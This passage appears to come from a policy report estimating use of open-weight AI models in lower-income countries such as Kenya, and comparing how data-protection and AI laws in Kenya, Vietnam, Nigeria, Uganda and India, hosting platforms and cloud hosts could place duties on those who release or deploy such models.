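Ollama normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on. A scan therefore finds only servers that someone has opened to the internet, often by mistake. It cannot find offline computers in clinics, ministry servers behind firewalls, or computers on the many home and mobile networks that block incoming requests.

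Hou, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, counted 155,423 Ollama servers in April 2025, among 320,102 services across 15 tools. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a January 2026 study with the scanning company Censys, found 175,108 in 130 countries. Other counts are far lower. LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) gives 12,269 for February, and insecurestack's *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* gives just over 25,000 for April. KIberblick's *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (2026) reports that the security company Rapid7 found 7,675 on 10 November.

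| Count | Ollama servers | Leading countries |
|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues, April 2025 | 155,423 | United States 111,728 and China 56,593, counting all 15 tools |
| SentinelLABS, over 293 days | 175,108 | China, with just over 30% |
| LeakIX, February 2026 | 12,269 | United States 1,829, China 1,712, France 1,425 |
| insecurestack, April 2026 | More than 25,000 | China, the United States, then Germany with 3,550 |
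| Rapid7, November 2026 | 7,675 | Germany 1,306, China 1,130, United States 1,097 |

Much of the variation comes from differences in method. SentinelLABS counted every server it saw over 293 days, and 36% of them appeared only once. About 23,000 appeared regularly, which is much closer to the counts from a single month. Counts also depend on which ports are scanned. Censys' *Ollama Drama* found 10,600 servers, more than a quarter of which were not on the usual port.

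Search engines for internet-connected devices have also become better at recognizing Ollama. Researchers at Cisco found 1,139 servers with a query that returned more than 25,000 for insecurestack seven months later, in April 2026. Better recognition explains part of that rise, so it does not mean that use grew 22-fold. Censys (2026) reported in October that exposed AI infrastructure of all kinds had grown 63% in nine months, which seems a more plausible rate.

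Few lower-income countries rank near the top of these counts. India is the only one in LeakIX's top ten, with 414 servers, or 3.4% of the total. It is also the only one in the top ten of SentinelLABS's scan, as listed by The Hacker News (2026). The security company UpGuard did an earlier count about a week after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and found 700 addresses running DeepSeek models. China, the United States and Germany together had 57% of them, and no other country had more than 5%.

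These results are weak evidence that people elsewhere do not use open-weight models. Microsoft's figure for India implies well over 100 million AI users, and 414 open servers have no obvious relation to that number. Servers are also often in a different country from their users. Amazon hosted 88,257 of the services that Hou and colleagues found, and Germany probably ranks so high because several of its companies rent servers cheaply to customers anywhere. If the firm in Dar es Salaam rented one of those servers, its medicines assistant would be counted in Germany's total.

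The lists of models installed on servers are an imperfect measure of use too. Rapid7 found traces of outside interference on 54.8% of the servers in its November scan, including models that strangers had apparently installed. A model's presence does not mean that anyone is using it. When insecurestack checked 254 servers in the EU, only 8 to 12% had a model running at any one time.

The scans show fairly well what kinds of models people run. In SentinelLABS's data, Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2 were the most common families however the researchers weighted the results. Of the compression formats they saw, 72% were 4-bit, and the most common model size was 8 to 14 billion parameters. This agrees with the download figures and suggests which compressed files a regulator should add to a list of hashes first.

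A national cybersecurity team could learn more from a scan than these companies do. It could search all the ports on its own country's addresses, repeat the search with the same settings every few months, and ask network companies to contact the owners of the servers it finds. SentinelLABS could not classify the network behind as many as 19% of the servers in its study, but a national authority can often require a local internet company to identify a customer.

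### Surveys of developers

Researchers can use a survey to ask developers where they are and which models they use. A survey is also the only one of these instruments that lets researchers ask whether a model runs on the developer's own machine, on a rented server or through another company's API. A regulator needs this information to work out who a legal duty could bind.

Lower-income countries seldom have a register of developers that researchers could sample at random. An online survey in English will mostly reach people in large cities who belong to professional networks, and the developer of a Swahili chatbot for farmers may never see it. Some respondents will not know which model they use, particularly if they buy a service from a company that does not name its model, as Cursor's customers did.

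Suppose a survey in Tanzania reaches 400 developers and 30% of them use open-weight models. If the sample were random, the true share would probably lie between 25.5% and 34.5%. That would be a good estimate of how many developers use such models, but it wouldn't show how many people do. The ministry's developer counts as one respondent but has two million users, while most of the others may have a few dozen. If the survey missed that developer, the estimated number of users would fall by two million.

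A survey should ask how many people used each product in the past month, and a separate inventory should cover the largest organisations one by one. Questions to the general public can help measure the use of apps, since most people can say whether they have used DeepSeek's, but few will know which model is behind a ministry's assistant.

### A range for Kenya

Kenya, a lower-middle-income country for which Microsoft has a separate figure, has roughly 34 million people of working age. The following procedure estimates how many of them use an open-weight model in a month, including through DeepSeek's own chatbot. Several inputs are assumptions, which a regulator should replace with local evidence.

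1. **Separate the routes.** Estimate use of DeepSeek's own chatbot, use of products that other organisations build on open-weight models, and use by people who run a model themselves. A different party is responsible in each case.
2. **Estimate all AI users.** Microsoft's figure for Kenya in early 2025 was 7.83%, or 2.7 million people. If use has since grown as fast as in the Global South as a whole, it is now 9.7%. Doubling that to allow for error in the phone adjustment gives 19.4%, or 6.6 million. The range is 2.7 to 6.6 million.
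3. **Estimate DeepSeek's share.** The lowest band on Microsoft's map of DeepSeek's market share is 5% or less, so assume 2 to 5% in regions where it is weak. Two to four times that is 4 to 20%. Applied to the range for all AI users, this gives about 110,000 to 1.3 million people.
4. **List the large products.** Ask ministries, banks, telephone companies, hospitals and charities which models they use and how many people they serve. Until they answer, the lower limit is zero. For the upper limit, assume one public service with two million users.
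5. **Estimate use of self-run models.** Kenya was not in LeakIX's top ten, where the tenth country had 256 open servers, so it had at most that many in LeakIX's count. If there are 100 hidden computers for every open one, with ten users each, the upper limit is about 260,000 people. The lower limit is close to zero.
6. **Combine the routes.** For the low estimate, assume that everyone who uses an open-weight model also uses DeepSeek's chatbot. For the high estimate, assume that nobody uses more than one route, and add the upper limits.

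| Route | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own chatbot | 110,000 | 1,300,000 |
| Products by other organisations | 0 | 2,000,000 |
| Self-run models | Close to 0 | 260,000 |
| Any open-weight model | 110,000 | About 3,600,000 |

The result is between 0.3% and 10.5% of working-age Kenyans, with the high estimate more than 30 times the low one. A second large product, or a popular phone app with a built-in model, could push the true share above 10.5%. The range for Tanzania would be less certain because its starting figure is an average for eight countries.

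The calculation leaves out downloads, OpenRouter tokens and scientific papers because none of them provides a usable number for Kenya. They are still useful for choosing which models to ask about, currently mostly Qwen, DeepSeek, Llama and Gemma, and mostly models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

Two fairly cheap steps would narrow the range considerably. The first is to ask 1,000 randomly chosen adults whether they used DeepSeek's chatbot in the past month. If 3% had, the true figure would probably be between 1.9% and 4.1%, or about 660,000 to 1.4 million people. The high estimate for that route would then be about twice the low one, instead of twelve times. The second is an inventory of the 50 or so largest public services and companies, which would replace the guess of zero to two million, the largest source of uncertainty in the table.

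The number of people who run models themselves would remain uncertain after both steps. The estimate of how many Kenyans use open-weight models outside DeepSeek's own chatbot ranges from almost nobody to about 2.3 million, so the public data cannot show whether this use is negligible or already larger than use of the chatbot.

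## Applying duties in the country where the model is used

A government can regulate a hospital or bank that it already licenses without knowing how many people use open-weight models. Those organisations and the local firms that adapt models for them are within its jurisdiction. Kenya, Nigeria, Uganda, India and Vietnam have taken different approaches to the duties these organisations and firms owe.

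For the year from July 2026, the World Bank classes a country as low-income if its income per person was $1,175 or less in 2025, and as lower-middle-income if it was above that but no more than $4,635, according to Our World in Data. *World Bank Economy Classification by Country* (2026) lists India, Kenya and Nigeria as lower-middle-income, and Uganda is low-income. Vietnam moved up a class in July after several years of rapid growth, according to the World Bank's *Who moves up and why?* (2026). It is still a useful comparison because it wrote its comprehensive AI law, which took effect in March, while it was lower-middle-income.

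| Country | Rule | Status in December 2026 | Who owes the duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | Data Protection Act 2019 | In force, with guidance on AI since July 2026 | Whoever processes personal data |
| Kenya | Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026 | Proposed; a Senate committee wants to drop it | Providers and deployers |
| Nigeria | Data Protection Act 2023 | In force | Whoever processes personal data |
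| Uganda | Data Protection and Privacy Act 2019 | In force | Whoever collects or processes personal data |
| India | Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 | Being phased in under rules from November 2025 | Whoever processes digital personal data |
| India | AI Governance Guidelines 2025 | Voluntary | Developers and deployers |
| Vietnam | Law on Artificial Intelligence 2025 | In force since 1 March 2026 | Developers, providers, deployers and users |

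### What Kenyan data-protection law asks of a local copy

Kenya's Data Protection Act applies to anyone who uses a model to process personal data about people in Kenya, wherever the model came from. The Office of the Data Protection Commissioner's *Guidance Note on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains what this means in practice. If a hospital in Nairobi runs Qwen3-8B on its own server to summarise patients' records, the hospital decides why and how to use the data, which makes it the data controller. It must then:

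1. register with the Office, if it meets the thresholds in the registration rules;
2. complete an impact assessment, a written study of the risks and safeguards, before it starts;
3. have explicit consent or another specific legal basis for using health data;
4. tell patients that it uses AI, and let them ask a person to review any significant decision that software made alone;
5. monitor the system's accuracy, keep a register of incidents and have a qualified auditor check the system regularly.

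The hospital would owe the same duties even if it had downloaded the model files from an anonymous mirror. The duties also give the authority some information about the model, since inspectors can ask for the impact assessment and the records.

Kenya's trigger for a new review is very different from the EU's one-third rule. The Office of the Data Protection Commissioner expects organisations to reassess the risks before any material change takes effect, including retraining, a new supplier or a new use. An organisation that replaces one system with another has to repeat the whole process. A hospital that switched from Qwen to Gemma would therefore need a fresh assessment even if it had done no training.

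Data-protection law also gives Kenyan organisations a reason to prefer a local copy to a foreign hosted service. In one of the Office's examples, a bank sends customers' transactions to an overseas company's fraud-detection system. The bank breaks the law both by having no data processing agreement with the company and by not checking how the other country protects personal data. If the bank ran an open-weight model on its own server in Nairobi, it would need neither the agreement nor the check.

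These duties are harder to apply to the releaser. The guidance defines an AI provider as anyone who makes a model available to others, "directly or through an intermediary", which includes the Hangzhou company when it uploads weights to Hugging Face. But the Act places its duties on those who process personal data, and the company never sees the hospital's records. It might have used Kenyans' personal data in training. The Office warns that being public does not by itself make data lawful to train on, but a Kenyan investigator would struggle to prove what a company in China had used.

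The Act also does not cover harms that involve no personal data. A pharmacist who asks a model for the usual dose for a 12-kilogram child has probably not identified anyone, so a wrong answer would fall outside the Act. A wrong diagnosis of a cassava leaf would also fall outside it. Anyone harmed would have to rely on other law, such as the right to compensation for defective goods and services in Article 46 of Kenya's constitution.

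Organisations that buy AI systems can fill part of this gap through their contracts. The Office of the Data Protection Commissioner tells them not to accept a system whose seller cannot show that it complies with the Act. In one example, a hospital network obtains documents on a model's architecture, data needs and explanations from the vendor before it signs. A hospital that buys from a local firm can at least require the firm to name the parent model and describe its changes, but one that downloads the weights itself has no vendor to ask and gets only the model card.

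### How Vietnam treats a firm that adapts a model

Vietnam's *Law on Artificial Intelligence* (National Assembly of Vietnam, 2025) regulates AI whether or not it uses personal data. It counts anyone who fine-tunes a model and controls its parameters or training data as a developer, however little computing they use. Sunbird would be a developer in Vietnam because of its work on Sunflower, even though that work used a tiny fraction of the computing that would matter under EU law.

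Under Vietnam's law, a provider is whoever puts an AI system on the market or into service under its own name, even if someone else developed it. If a firm in Hanoi built a medicines assistant on Qwen3 and sold it to a hospital under its own brand, the firm would be both developer and provider, and the hospital using it would be the deployer. Conventus Law's *Companies Developing and Using AI in Vietnam* notes that many companies there still assume only the model's developer is responsible. The law has no separate category for importers and no exemption for open weights.

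The Hanoi firm would have to take these steps:

1. Classify the assistant as high, medium or low risk. A system that could seriously damage someone's health is high-risk.
2. If the risk is high or medium, notify the Ministry of Science and Technology of the result through an online portal before putting the assistant into service.
3. If it is high, show that the assistant meets the law's requirements on risk management, data quality, documentation and human supervision. The firm can assess this itself, unless the prime minister has put that kind of system on a list that requires outside certification.
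4. After a serious incident, fix, suspend or recall the system and tell the authorities. The hospital must also report the incident.

If the hospital changes the system in a way that increases its risk, it has to work with the firm to reclassify it. Systems that were already operating on 1 March 2026 have until March 2027 to comply, or until September 2027 if they are medical, educational or financial. Many of the law's provisions still needed detailed government rules around the time it took effect, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *New Law on Artificial Intelligence Takes Effect on 1 March 2026*.

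The most important rule for open-weight models is the one on compensation. If a high-risk system causes harm even though everyone operated it correctly, the deployer must compensate the victim. The deployer can then seek reimbursement from the provider or developer, but only if they have agreed to this. The hospital may have such an agreement with the Hanoi firm. The firm has none with Alibaba, because it downloaded Qwen3 under the Apache licence, which disclaims liability to the extent the law allows. The firm therefore bears the cost if it has an agreement with the hospital, and otherwise the hospital does.

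This helps the patient, who can claim from a local hospital without proving which company in the chain made the mistake. But the hospital and the firm have to pay for faults that Alibaba was better placed to find. Vietnam's National Assembly encouraged providers and deployers to take out liability insurance, though insurers would have trouble pricing the risk of a model that few people have tested in Vietnamese hospitals.

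Vietnam can also require certain important applications in essential sectors to run on national AI infrastructure. The authorities could then see where a model was running, which no release-based duty allows. But users could no longer run the model on their own machines, which is one of the main attractions of open-weight models, and a rural clinic would lose its AI assistant whenever its connection failed.

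### Nigeria, Uganda and India

Nigeria and Uganda have data-protection acts similar to Kenya's. A hospital in Lagos or Kampala that puts patients' records into a model is responsible for what happens to those records. Both acts also give people some protection against decisions made by software alone. The duties in both acts apply regardless of how a model was released or how much computing power was used to train it.

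India's act is narrower than Kenya's. It has no general right to human review of automated decisions, and it does not cover personal data that people have made public themselves, so developers have more freedom to train on public posts in India than in Kenya. In November 2025, the government issued rules that gave organisations 18 months to prepare for the main duties. That month it also published its AI Governance Guidelines, which rely on existing laws and voluntary measures instead of a new AI statute.

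Sector rules can be stricter. India's Medical Devices Rules of 2017 cover software intended for diagnosis or treatment, and importers of such software need a licence. A general-purpose model is probably not a medical device when an Indian firm downloads it, because its developer did not intend it for diagnosis or treatment. Once the firm sells it for either purpose, the firm becomes a device manufacturer and needs its own licence. The health regulator can then examine the finished product without tracing every copy of the weights.

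### Whether these laws reach a foreign releaser

All four data-protection acts can apply to companies abroad. Nigeria's, for example, covers a foreign company that processes personal data about people in Nigeria. Regulators have used such powers. Nigeria's competition and consumer commission fined Meta $220 million in July 2024, largely over its treatment of WhatsApp users' data, and a tribunal upheld the fine in 2025. In July 2025 Uganda's data-protection office ordered Google to register with it, rejecting the argument that companies without an office in Uganda were exempt.

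Meta and Google have millions of users in Africa and earn money from them, so they have good reasons to respond to authorities there. Both also handle those users' data. DeepSeek handles users' data through its chatbot, so Ugandan or Nigerian data protection law could cover that service, even if collecting a fine from DeepSeek would be harder. When a clinic runs DeepSeek's weights offline, DeepSeek receives no data, so these laws do not cover the company.

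Vietnam's law comes closer. It applies to foreign organisations "involved in AI-related activities in Vietnam". Foreign providers of high-risk systems must have a legal contact point in the country, and if a system needs outside certification, its provider must have an office or an authorised representative there. But Alibaba does not sell the Hanoi firm's medicines assistant, so it would at most be a developer of part of it, and the law does not require foreign developers to have a contact in Vietnam.

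Ngugi (2026), in *AI Bill Moves to Senate Committee as Public Input Window Opens*, argued that Kenya's power lies in regulating how organisations use AI there, since no Kenyan regulator can make a Silicon Valley company open its code for an audit. The problem is a little different for open-weight models, because a Kenyan investigator already has the weights and can test them without anyone's permission. But the investigator cannot get the training data, the developer's own safety results or a promise to fix what the tests find.

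### Why developers choose open-weight models

Any duty on local firms affects how attractive open-weight models are to them. Munga attributes African developers' choices to affordability, access and control rather than loyalty to China or interest in having the most advanced model. A downloaded model has no per-use fee. This helps a firm that charges clinics a fixed price in shillings, because its dollar costs would otherwise rise with every question.

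Small models also suit the phones and computers people have, which is partly why Sunbird used Google's Gemma for newer work. According to Munga, the smaller Gemma models cost about as much to train as Qwen 3, and they can handle speech, which matters where many people cannot read well. Sunbird could switch models because its most valuable asset, its collection of Ugandan texts and recordings, works with either company's model.

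China Daily's *Chinese AI gains ground in Africa* (2026) gives similar reasons. China Daily is a Chinese state newspaper with an interest in showing that Africans welcome Chinese technology, but it quotes independent researchers. Lawrence Nderu of Jomo Kenyatta University of Agriculture and Technology said that open weights let African teams host systems locally, protect sensitive data and fine-tune models on their own material. He wanted them to use foreign models as "scaffolding" for training researchers and building African-language benchmarks, and warned policymakers to assess the risks to personal data. His agreement with an analyst at an American think tank makes it more likely that these are developers' real motives.

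China Daily also describes Yotu Health, a Kenyan phone assistant that helps people monitor their blood sugar and manage their medication. Its developers used technology from DeepWisdom, a company in Xiamen. An assistant like this would handle sensitive health data, and a mistake could injure someone, so a government might reasonably want rules for such products.

### What Kenya's AI bill would have cost small firms

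Kenya's Senate began considering a dedicated AI law in April 2026. The Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest The Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026* (2026) describes an AI commissioner who could inspect systems, demand information and impose fines. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems, including those in healthcare, farming and finance, would have to assess risks and effects on human rights before deployment, keep datasets and documentation, and make the systems' decisions explainable.

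A deployer would be any person or company that puts an AI system into service or uses it professionally, according to the definition quoted in Oraro's *The Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026*. Anyone who deployed a high-risk system without the risk assessment could face a fine of up to 5 million shillings (about $39,000), two years in prison, or both. Directors who knew of the offence and failed to prevent it could also be guilty.

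The demand for records suits open-weight models least. Ngugi pointed out that a developer who adapts somebody else's model cannot produce an audit trail for the data it was trained on. A firm that rented a closed model would have the same problem, because the developers of leading closed models do not share their training data. Honest firms would risk prosecution for lacking documents that only the model's original developer, such as Alibaba or OpenAI, could supply.

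Lawyers raised other burdens. Bowmans noted that companies would have to disclose a system's purpose, its level of automation and their steps against bias, however low the risk. Oraro worried that small businesses could be liable for the results of using AI tools made by others, such as image generators. *The Artificial Intelligence Bill 2027*, a legal analysis from the University of Nairobi, adds annual compliance reports and warns of overlapping mandates.

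Even feasible paperwork takes up a lot of a small firm's time if the firm has to repeat it often. Take a start-up of four people, each working 48 weeks a year. If the two impact assessments need eight weeks of one person's time, they use about 4% of the firm's yearly labour. If the firm changes its base model three times a year, as it might when better ones appear every few months, and has to repeat everything each time, the share rises to 12.5%, or half of one employee's year. The firm might then keep an older and worse model to avoid the work.

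The technology committee of Kenya's Senate rejected the bill in October because it considered the penalties too harsh and the rules too heavy for a young industry. Ngugi (2026), in *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board*, found the concern reasonable, since much of the country's AI industry is made up of low-margin start-ups that adapt open-source tools. On 4 December, Whitehead (2026), in *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy*, reported that the committee had recommended that the Senate not proceed with the bill. The committee wants a national policy first.

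The committee had a strong case against the prison terms and the impossible record-keeping requirements. Its case against risk assessments is weaker, because the Data Protection Act already requires them for AI in health, lending and recruitment. Dropping the bill would also drop its public register of high-risk systems, including those county governments use. A register that listed each system's parent model and number of users would have supplied much of the information missing from estimates of open-weight use in Kenya, at little cost to the firms.

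### Who would test the models

Kenya and Vietnam leave most of the testing to the organisations they regulate. Kenya's guidance calls for audits by a qualified internal or independent auditor, while Vietnam relies on self-assessment and registered certification bodies. India announced an AI Safety Institute in January 2025 that is meant to work through universities and other research partners. Sharing the work this way makes sense for small authorities, since even the European Commission began enforcement with only a few dozen evaluation staff.

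Computing power is not the main obstacle to testing small models. If a regulator tests a medicines assistant with 1,000 questions in Swahili, and each answer is 300 tokens long, the model must generate 300,000 tokens. A computer that generates 30 tokens a second would finish in under three hours.

Checking the answers takes far longer. If two pharmacists who speak Swahili each spend five minutes on every answer, they need 167 hours between them, or about a month of full-time work for one person. Fifty such products would take 8,300 hours, or more than four years for one full-time pharmacist. The regulator would also have to repeat at least part of this work whenever a firm changed its model.

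### What African countries could do together

Countries that share a language could divide this work. If Tanzania, Kenya, Uganda and two of their neighbours tested those 50 products together, each would contribute less than one pharmacist's working year. They could also publish results for the most popular base models, so a small firm could choose a sound one before starting work on a product.

In 2013 medicines regulators in Zambia, Zimbabwe, Botswana and Namibia started ZaZiBoNa, a scheme in which their experts assess applications for new medicines together and each country then makes its own decision. A shared testing centre for AI models could work the same way, so that each government would keep its right to refuse a product. Vietnam's law already encourages a form of this cooperation by promoting mutual recognition of assessments with other countries.

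The African Union's Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy could provide a political basis for such a testing centre. The AU's Executive Council endorsed the strategy, which runs to 2030, in July 2024. It encourages member states to write national strategies, build skills and infrastructure, manage risks and cooperate. But it is not a treaty, so it places no duties on Alibaba, a Kenyan start-up or a member government. The centre would need its own budget and staff, and national regulators would have to agree to use its results.

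### The World AI Cooperation Organization

A second joint arrangement, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), comes from China. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish it. Ten of them are African and 12 are Asian, according to Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body* (2026). The African members listed in ITEdgeNews' *TICON Africa Backs Global AI Cooperation Body* include Kenya, Ethiopia, Senegal and South Africa but not Nigeria or Uganda.

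According to *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, the agreement aims to promote international cooperation and make AI "beneficial, safe and fair". These are shared aims for governments, and none obliges a company to test a model or answer a foreign regulator's questions.

Supporters see the organisation as a way to spread access and influence. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that President Xi Jinping presented it as an answer to the call of the Global South. At the same event, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that a handful of countries or companies should not govern AI and that "every nation needs a seat at the table". TICON Africa, the group in the ITEdgeNews report, argues that membership lets African countries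 help write standards they would otherwise import.

Cheung and Wang compare WAICO with the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China founded about a decade earlier to offer development finance. WAICO mainly offers access to models, which they observe developing countries have already received. This weakens the claim that WAICO is needed for access. Uganda is not a listed member, yet Sunbird built Sunflower on Qwen without asking permission. WAICO could add more by helping with what a download does not provide, such as computing power, training and tests in local languages.

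Critics worry that Chinese standards will spread with the models. The law professor Zhang Huibin also predicts this, but approves of it. In the article that Cheung and Wang discuss, Zhang calls spreading standards this way more sustainable and persuasive than exporting rules alone.

So far, the laws themselves give this prediction little support. Vietnam's AI law took many of its concepts from the EU's AI Act, according to Rajah & Tann Asia, even though Chinese models are freely available in Vietnam. Sunbird's use of Google's Gemma also suggests that developers are not locked into Chinese models. Other standards may spread less visibly, such as which politically sensitive questions a model refuses to answer. A government that accepted test results from a Chinese-led body would also accept that body's choice of what to test.

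The risk therefore depends more on whether a country can check its models than on where it gets them. Kenya could join WAICO, use Qwen and still test both Qwen and Gemma with questions written by Kenyan pharmacists. It could also use its membership to ask for a named contact, warnings about faults and the hashes of affected files, which it cannot demand from a company in Hangzhou. China has the legal power to make its developers provide these, but WAICO's published aims do not commit China to using that power.

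## Comparing other places to attach a duty

No Kenyan authority can make Alibaba send it warnings or file hashes, but governments could place duties on the platforms that host the files, the companies that run models for others, the organisations that use them or the makers of the chips. Governments could also demand more from the releaser, before or after publication, or hold sellers liable for harm.

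The options differ in whom they bind (reach), what they let an authority see (sight) and whether they change what runs on the user's machine (effect). They would also cost a small developer different amounts, such as the firm in Dar es Salaam that makes the medicines assistant.

### Stricter tests before release

Developers have no common standard for deciding when to publish an advanced model's weights. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out that one company can judge a model too dangerous to release while another publishes a similar one with minimal evaluation. They propose tiered release, in which the evidence about a model's risks determines how openly its developer shares it. The developer can publish the weights if there is credible evidence that the risks are under control, and withholds them or restricts access if there is a credible threat of misuse.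 AI safety institutes and specialists in fields such as biosecurity would define the thresholds and assess the models, and governments would enforce the results.

Tse and colleagues describe a similar scheme with three zones.

| Zone | Risk | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even if someone removes the safeguards | Publishes the weights with documentation |
| Yellow | Tolerable only if the developer and hosting platforms take precautions | Releases the model in stages, or only to approved users |
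| Red | Unacceptable | Suspends the release |

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages in 2026. Selected security partners tested it first, then more people got access, including through an API, and Z.ai published the weights last. By early October, somebody had uploaded a version with its refusals removed and advertised it for cyberattacks. Releasing the model in stages gave Z.ai a chance to stop and gave defenders some time to prepare, but it could not protect anyone once the weights were public.

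Testers of an open-weight model therefore have to fine-tune it for harmful tasks themselves, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Even then, current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe, as the machine-learning professor David Krueger told Canadian legislators (cited in Zhang 2026, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*). Zhang proposes that testers specify in advance which attacker they have in mind, including that person's or group's skill, money and time. A model that gives little help to a lone amateur may still be useful to a well-funded team.

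Tse and colleagues also make the threshold depend on how well a society can withstand misuse and recover from it. The same model could then be acceptable in one country and unacceptable in another, but publishing the weights releases them to every country at once. A developer in Beijing that assumed all hospitals repair their software as quickly as those in Chinese cities could put Tanzanian hospitals that take longer at risk. A rule could require developers to consider less protected countries, but letting the least prepared country set the limit would block many releases that other countries could handle.

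Testing before release would cost the firm in Dar es Salaam nothing if it were required only for the most advanced models. Tse and colleagues recommend lighter checks for models well behind the best closed ones, a group that includes nearly every model a clinic could run on its own computer.

### Monitoring by the releaser

Tse and colleagues suggest that developers collect indirect signals of how people use downloaded copies:

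- **Abuse of similar hosted models.** If customers of an API keep trying to make a model write malicious code, people with downloaded copies are probably trying the same thing.
- **Public derivatives.** The developer can search hosting platforms for altered versions of its model and test them.
- **Shared warnings.** Developers, platforms and users can report incidents to a common early-warning system.

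If Alibaba used all of these to look for problems with Qwen3-14B, it would find Sunflower, which is public, but not the private version the firm made from it. Alibaba could learn that the medicines assistant had given a wrong dose in Swahili only if the clinic or the firm reported it. Someone there would have to notice the error, know that the product was based on Qwen and know where to report it.

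A duty on releasers to publish a contact address and respond to reports would therefore be useful, and the firm would only have to write an email. But the duty would not get a fix installed on the clinic's computer. Tse and colleagues accept that indirect signals can reveal types of misuse without restoring the developer's ability to monitor its model.

A stricter law could require the software released with the weights to report back to the developer. But users could run the weights with other software, and many would have good reason to. For example, a hospital that chose to run a model locally to keep patients' records in Nairobi would not want the software to send those records to a developer in Hangzhou.

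### Duties on hosting platforms

Tse and colleagues regard hosting platforms and deployers as the main points of control after release. A platform can check who downloads a dangerous model, take down a page or warn users about a fault. Rules could also require it to keep parent tags and licences attached to derivatives, block exact copies of files it has removed and publish estimates of downloads by country.

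Checking new uploads by hand would be expensive. People upload as many as about 210 Qwen derivatives to Hugging Face a day. If a reviewer spent 15 minutes on each, the platform would need seven reviewers working every day for Qwen alone. Automatically testing whether models refuse dangerous requests would be much cheaper. If each model gave 50-token answers to 100 such requests, it would generate 5,000 tokens, which takes under three minutes at 30 tokens a second. One computer could test a day's uploads in about ten hours, not counting the time to load the models.

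The test would find models without refusals, but it wouldn't show who intends to misuse them, and some of those models serve legitimate research. A platform could label them all and reserve removal or identity checks for the most capable. Like removals in general, these measures would mostly affect casual users.

Identity checks on every download would be a much greater burden for small developers in lower-income countries. Gladstein (2026) notes in *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* that closed models generally require a credit card from a trusted bank, which excludes billions of people, while anyone can download an open-weight model. Identity checks would take that access away from developers who lack the required document.

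### Duties on cloud and inference companies

Companies that run models for others can shut off access to them, a form of control that developers give up when they release a model's weights. When the US Commerce Department restricted foreign access to Anthropic's two most advanced models in June 2026, Anthropic switched them off for everyone because it could not check its customers' nationality in real time (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

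A regulator's order to stop hosting an open-weight model would be less effective, because customers could move to another company that runs the same weights. A clinic that depends on the model would benefit from being able to switch.

Few lower-income countries could give such an order to a company on their own territory. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites a 2024 count of public cloud regions. Only 39 countries had any, and 30 of those countries had regions with the processors that AI needs. China and the United States together had 49 of these AI-capable regions, and the rest of the world had 52. A Tanzanian rule would have to bind the local customer, who could then require certain terms in the contract with a foreign host.

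The most useful terms would be fairly cheap. The host would name the exact model and version, tell customers before changing it, and regularly check the hashes of the files on its servers. Those checks could have exposed the altered DeepSeek model at Prime Intellect. The clinic could keep the record of questions and answers itself, so that a health regulator could investigate an error without a foreign company storing patients' data.

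Stricter rules, such as full identity checks and permanent logs, would raise prices and encourage people who use small models to run them on their own machines. Most downloads are of small models, so many users could do that easily.

### What two House committees learned about tracking

On 20 November 2026, the US House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The committees found that businesses across the economy already use these models, but that much of this use is hard to track. According to the Select Committee's press release, *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), the investigation also covered the models' origins and training, and how companies around the world acquire them.

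Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on American servers. One version powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash, a food delivery company, had deployed 25 Chinese model families that cost at least $5,000 each to run. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) points out that neither company had paid a Chinese developer or signed a contract with one, so spending figures are a poor guide to such use. Anysphere, which makes Cursor, had not told customers that Composer 2 was based on Kimi.

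The committees' foreword says that people can rename a model and build it into other products without disclosing its origin, which makes it harder to track than equipment. The report's broadest measure of use is again a share of downloads. Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on the leading platform over the previous year, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

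The two Republican chairmen who wrote the report want American companies to use fewer Chinese models, and chose illustrative examples rather than a representative sample. Their evidence about tracking is still fairly strong because much of it comes from the companies themselves. The evidence would apply equally to an American model such as Gemma, which people can also download without signing a contract.

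The investigation also suggests that asking companies directly works. DoorDash could list the models it used and estimate how long each would take to replace, which was up to six months for one model embedded in a larger system and almost no time for most of the others. The authorities had no routine way to get this information.

### A list of the models inside a product

The chairmen make 12 recommendations in five groups, one of which is headed "Know What Is Running". Two of their proposals serve that aim directly: a standard for recording where a model came from, and an "AI bill of materials" that would help buyers identify the models in a product and trace their origins.

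The chairmen also want the government to evaluate Chinese models systematically and to keep them out of federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure, according to Smalley (2026) in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*. Bot Mutiny adds that a narrow waiver process would allow exceptions to the federal ban.

For the medicines assistant, a bill of materials could record that Alibaba developed Qwen3-14B, that Sunbird turned it into Sunflower, and that the firm fine-tuned Sunflower on questions about medicines and compressed it to 4 bits. It should also include the hashes of the installed files and the date of the last safety test. The firm could probably write this in an hour or two and update it after changing the model.

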